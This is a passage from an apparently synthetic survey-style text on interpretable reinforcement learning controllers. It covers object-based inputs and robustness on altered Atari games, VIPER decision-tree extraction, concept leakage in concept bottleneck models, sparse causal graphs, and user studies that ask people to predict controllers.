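The approach also requires someone to supply the named quantities. Delfosse and colleagues read the objects from the game's memory instead of detecting them in the image. When they simulated a detector that missed 5% of objects and misplaced the rest by a few pixels, the neural version learned about as well in every game they tested except Kangaroo. In Ms. Pac-Man, a list of objects leaves out the maze, which the controller needs.

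### Simplified Atari games

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, examined how common such false cues are. They took controllers trained on 17 ordinary Atari games and tested them on 32 altered versions of those games, most of them simpler. Other researchers had already trained most of the controllers. In the altered Pong, the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the controller, so the opponent's paddle no longer reveals the ball's height. The table gives scores before and after three of the changes for image-based controllers trained with three common methods.

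| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent sometimes stands still | 19 to −15 | 18 to −15 | 9 to 6 |
| Boxing, player's character is red | 92 to −2 | 99 to −1 | 94 to −3 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies or falling coconuts | 9,669 to 19 | 13,525 to 0 | 6,244 to 0 |

To check whether the changes made the games easier, Blüml and colleagues recruited about 130 people online. Each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and the altered version for 15 minutes each. People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games tested. IMPALA, the most robust of the image-based methods, lost more than half its score in 10 of them.

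The object-based decision trees had the smallest overall drop, about 20%. Colour changes had little effect on object-based controllers, but most gameplay changes still caused large losses. A controller that receives named objects therefore avoids some false cues, but it can still learn others from the objects' positions and movements.

IMPALA kept most of its Pong score even though nobody can read its rule, so a controller does not have to be interpretable to be robust. However, IMPALA's ordinary Pong score was only about half that of the other two methods.

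### Extracting a decision tree

Delfosse and colleagues extracted their trees with VIPER, a method that Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, developed to make controllers easier to check by computer. It starts from a trained neural network that can also estimate the total reward for each action. VIPER then repeats these steps:

1. Run the latest tree, or the network in the first round, and collect labelled data as in DAgger, with the network in place of the human expert.
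2. Resample all the data so far, so that situations where a mistake costs more appear more often.
3. Fit a new decision tree to the resampled data.

When VIPER resamples, it weights each situation by the value of the best action minus the value of the worst. A situation whose two actions are worth 10 and 9.9 gets a weight of 0.1, while one whose actions are worth 10 and 0 gets a weight of 10 and is 100 times as likely to appear in the new sample. The tree can then use its limited number of tests on the situations where the choice of action matters most. At the end, VIPER keeps the tree that performs best.

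| Task | Network's score | Tree's score | Nodes in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing | 200 | 200 | 3 |
| Simplified Pong without an opponent | 250 | 250 | 31 |
| Atari Pong | 21 | 21 | 769 |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated runner | 4,189 | 4,014 | 9,757 |

Each node in a tree is either a test or a final action. The pole-balancing tree has one test and two actions, and it reads only one of its four inputs. Finding a simple rule also identified the relevant input, so the designer did not have to choose it beforehand.

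The trees in the table get larger as the number of inputs rises from four for the pole to 17 for the half-cheetah, but the tasks also get harder, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the inputs. In Atari Pong, where the inputs stayed the same, tree size depended heavily on the score required. A tree with 31 nodes was enough to draw with the opponent on average. Scoring 20 took 127 nodes, about a sixth of the 769 needed for a perfect 21. With plain DAgger, a score of 20 took 3,459 nodes.

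Bastani and colleagues' Pong trees could not have learned the fault of following the opponent, which no one had yet discovered, because their inputs described only the ball and the controller's own paddle.

A tree with 769 nodes has 384 tests, which is too many for most people to remember. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticizes VIPER because people cannot work through deep trees themselves, even though the tests behind an action can always be computed. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees are also larger than they need to be for their performance. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends VIPER to several agents that act together. Kohler and colleagues found that no type of policy had the best balance of performance and interpretability across tasks, so trees are not always the best choice.

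Computers can check large trees more easily than people can. In the simplified Pong, a program found a starting position from which the paddle controlled by the tree would swing back and forth and miss the ball. Bastani and colleagues added one test to the tree, and the program then proved that the corrected tree never loses. The original network did not fail from that position, so the extraction had introduced the mistake. A designer who reads the tree but runs the network may therefore be reading a rule that the network doesn't follow. Running the tree itself avoids this problem, but any performance lost in the extraction remains lost.

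### Adding inputs without names

If the named quantities leave something out, the designer can add a few learned numbers to them, as Lanier and colleagues do in a method called PSRL-K. One network learns to estimate the named quantities from images, using true values from a simulator. A second network learns only from the reward and produces K unnamed numbers. The controller receives both sets.

Across six tasks, the controller usually learned well from named estimates alone (K = 0), and adding unnamed numbers helped little. The exception was Mountain Car, where the controller with only named estimates did worse than one that learned directly from images, and adding two unnamed numbers helped. It therefore makes sense to start with named estimates alone and add unnamed numbers only if they improve performance.

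Named estimates also help the designer diagnose failures. If the pole falls, the designer can check whether the controller estimated the angle wrongly or estimated it correctly but moved the wrong way. This check becomes less reliable as the controller uses more unnamed numbers. *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) similarly conjectures that more unnamed numbers reduce interpretability, but does not test this.

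Removing the unnamed part can reduce performance in larger systems. The language model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) has an unnamed channel for whatever its concepts don't capture. Without that channel, the model's score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, levelled off at about 0.31 instead of 0.36. The concepts then accounted for 100% of the model's internal signal, but only because there was no other channel to carry it. A perfect score on such a measure is therefore not evidence that the concepts are good.

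A short list of learned concepts can also be hard to interpret. The Go-playing controller in *Prism* (2026) chooses its moves through numbered concepts and won every game against the program GnuGo. Concept C47 was active in 33% of positions, but replacing its moves with random ones lowered the win rate by only 9.4 percentage points. Doing the same for C16, active in 15.4% of positions, lowered it by 48.2 points. The test identifies the concept that matters most, but readers can't tell from the label "C16" what those positions have in common.

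### What a named input can hide

An input can carry more information than its name suggests, which can make the name misleading. Suppose a heater's encoder outputs a score between 0 and 1 for "the room is cold". In a cold room, the score is 0.91 if someone is home and 0.99 if nobody is. A person would read both scores as "cold", but the decision stage can learn to heat at 0.91 and stay off at 0.99. The explanation "it heated because the room was cold" would then omit that the heating also depended on someone being home.

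Researchers call this leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures it as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here y is the correct output, c is the yes-or-no value of the concept, ĉ is the score, and H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. If someone is home on half of all cold evenings, knowing only that the room is cold leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the right action. Knowing the score leaves none, so the leakage on cold evenings is 1 bit.

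*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) discusses a well-known example in which a model has to decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, using only its scores for the concepts "this is a 4" and "this is a 5". None of the images contain a 4 or a 5, so both concepts are always false and their true values can't help the model decide. But the scores still vary with the shape of the digit, and *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) explains that they preserve enough of the image's structure for the model to predict the answer.

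Rounding every score to yes or no removes much, but not always all, of the hidden information. *Promises and Pitfalls* found that even a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured more about the digits than one might expect. Accurate concepts can also carry hidden information, so *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) tests whether the model's scores for the concepts that should be least useful for the task predict the answer better than those concepts' true values do.

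Leakage is often a sign that the named list is incomplete. In the heater example, the encoder leaked occupancy because the decision stage needed it and had no other source. A designer can check for this by comparing the controller's performance with exact scores and with rounded ones. If rounding causes a large drop, the better remedy is probably to add the missing variable under its own name. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) also suggests removing the most important concepts. If performance hardly falls, the remaining concepts are probably carrying information that their names do not cover.

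An unnamed channel makes the problem worse, because the decision stage can use it while the named inputs appear to explain the action. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) counts such side channels as a source of leakage, and notes that restricting a model to its named concepts can substantially lower its performance. Most of this research concerns image classifiers, but leakage could also occur in PSRL-K. Its state estimates are trained partly on the reward, so their small errors could come to encode useful information.

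### Counting causes instead of inputs

Another approach is to simplify the relationships between quantities. *CauseOccam* (Volodin, 2021), a master's thesis, gives the example of choosing a restaurant because it has vegan sandwiches. That explanation has one cause, whereas a model that uses every pixel in a menu photo has thousands, some of which may be false cues such as the menu's style.

CauseOccam learns a set of features from images, together with a model that predicts each feature's next value. The model is a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Training gives every possible arrow an on-off switch and minimizes the number switched on while the model still predicts well enough. On benchmark tasks, the method could find the sparsest graph for the learned features.

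A causal graph for a heater could have five causes (the temperature, the window, the time, the wall colour and the heating action) and four effects (the next values of all but the heating action), which allows 5 × 4 = 20 arrows. If the next temperature depends on the current temperature, the window and the heating, and every other effect depends only on its own previous value, the graph needs only six arrows. One of the six links the wall colour to its own next value, so a sparse graph can still include an irrelevant feature.

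A sparse graph makes the environment easier to explain, but the controller's rule may still be complicated. The features also have no names, so a person has to work out what each one represents before they can interpret the arrows.

### Asking people to predict the controller

The most direct evidence would come from giving people controllers with different numbers of inputs and asking them to predict the actions. Few studies do this. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) observes that research on concept bottlenecks makes large promises about interpretability but rarely tests them with people. The studies that do ask people to predict a controller's actions mostly vary how they present the policy:

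- *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gave participants a decision tree, a list of rules or a simple network for the pole task, and asked what it would do in five situations.
- *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) showed people a sample of an agent's decisions and asked them to predict its actions in other situations.
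- *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) compared trees with written explanations, and weighted each prediction by the participant's confidence.

A person can follow a rule without understanding it. Qian and colleagues gave participants a decision tree and questions with values such as "Feature 2 = 6909.615". Participants could find the tree's answer by comparing numbers, without knowing what Feature 2 was or whether the action made sense.

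*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) describes an experiment on prediction models that would also suit controllers. It varies the number of features and whether people can see inside the model, then measures how well people simulate the model, how far they depart from its predictions, and whether they notice its mistakes. A version for controllers could compare five inputs with 20, with and without input names, while keeping the number of tests in the tree the same.

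The choice of test situations would matter as much as the choice of inputs. Someone who believed the Pong controller was following the ball, when it was really following the opponent's paddle, would still predict most of its moves correctly, because the two are nearly always at the same height. Only situations in which they are far apart would reveal whether that person understood the controller.
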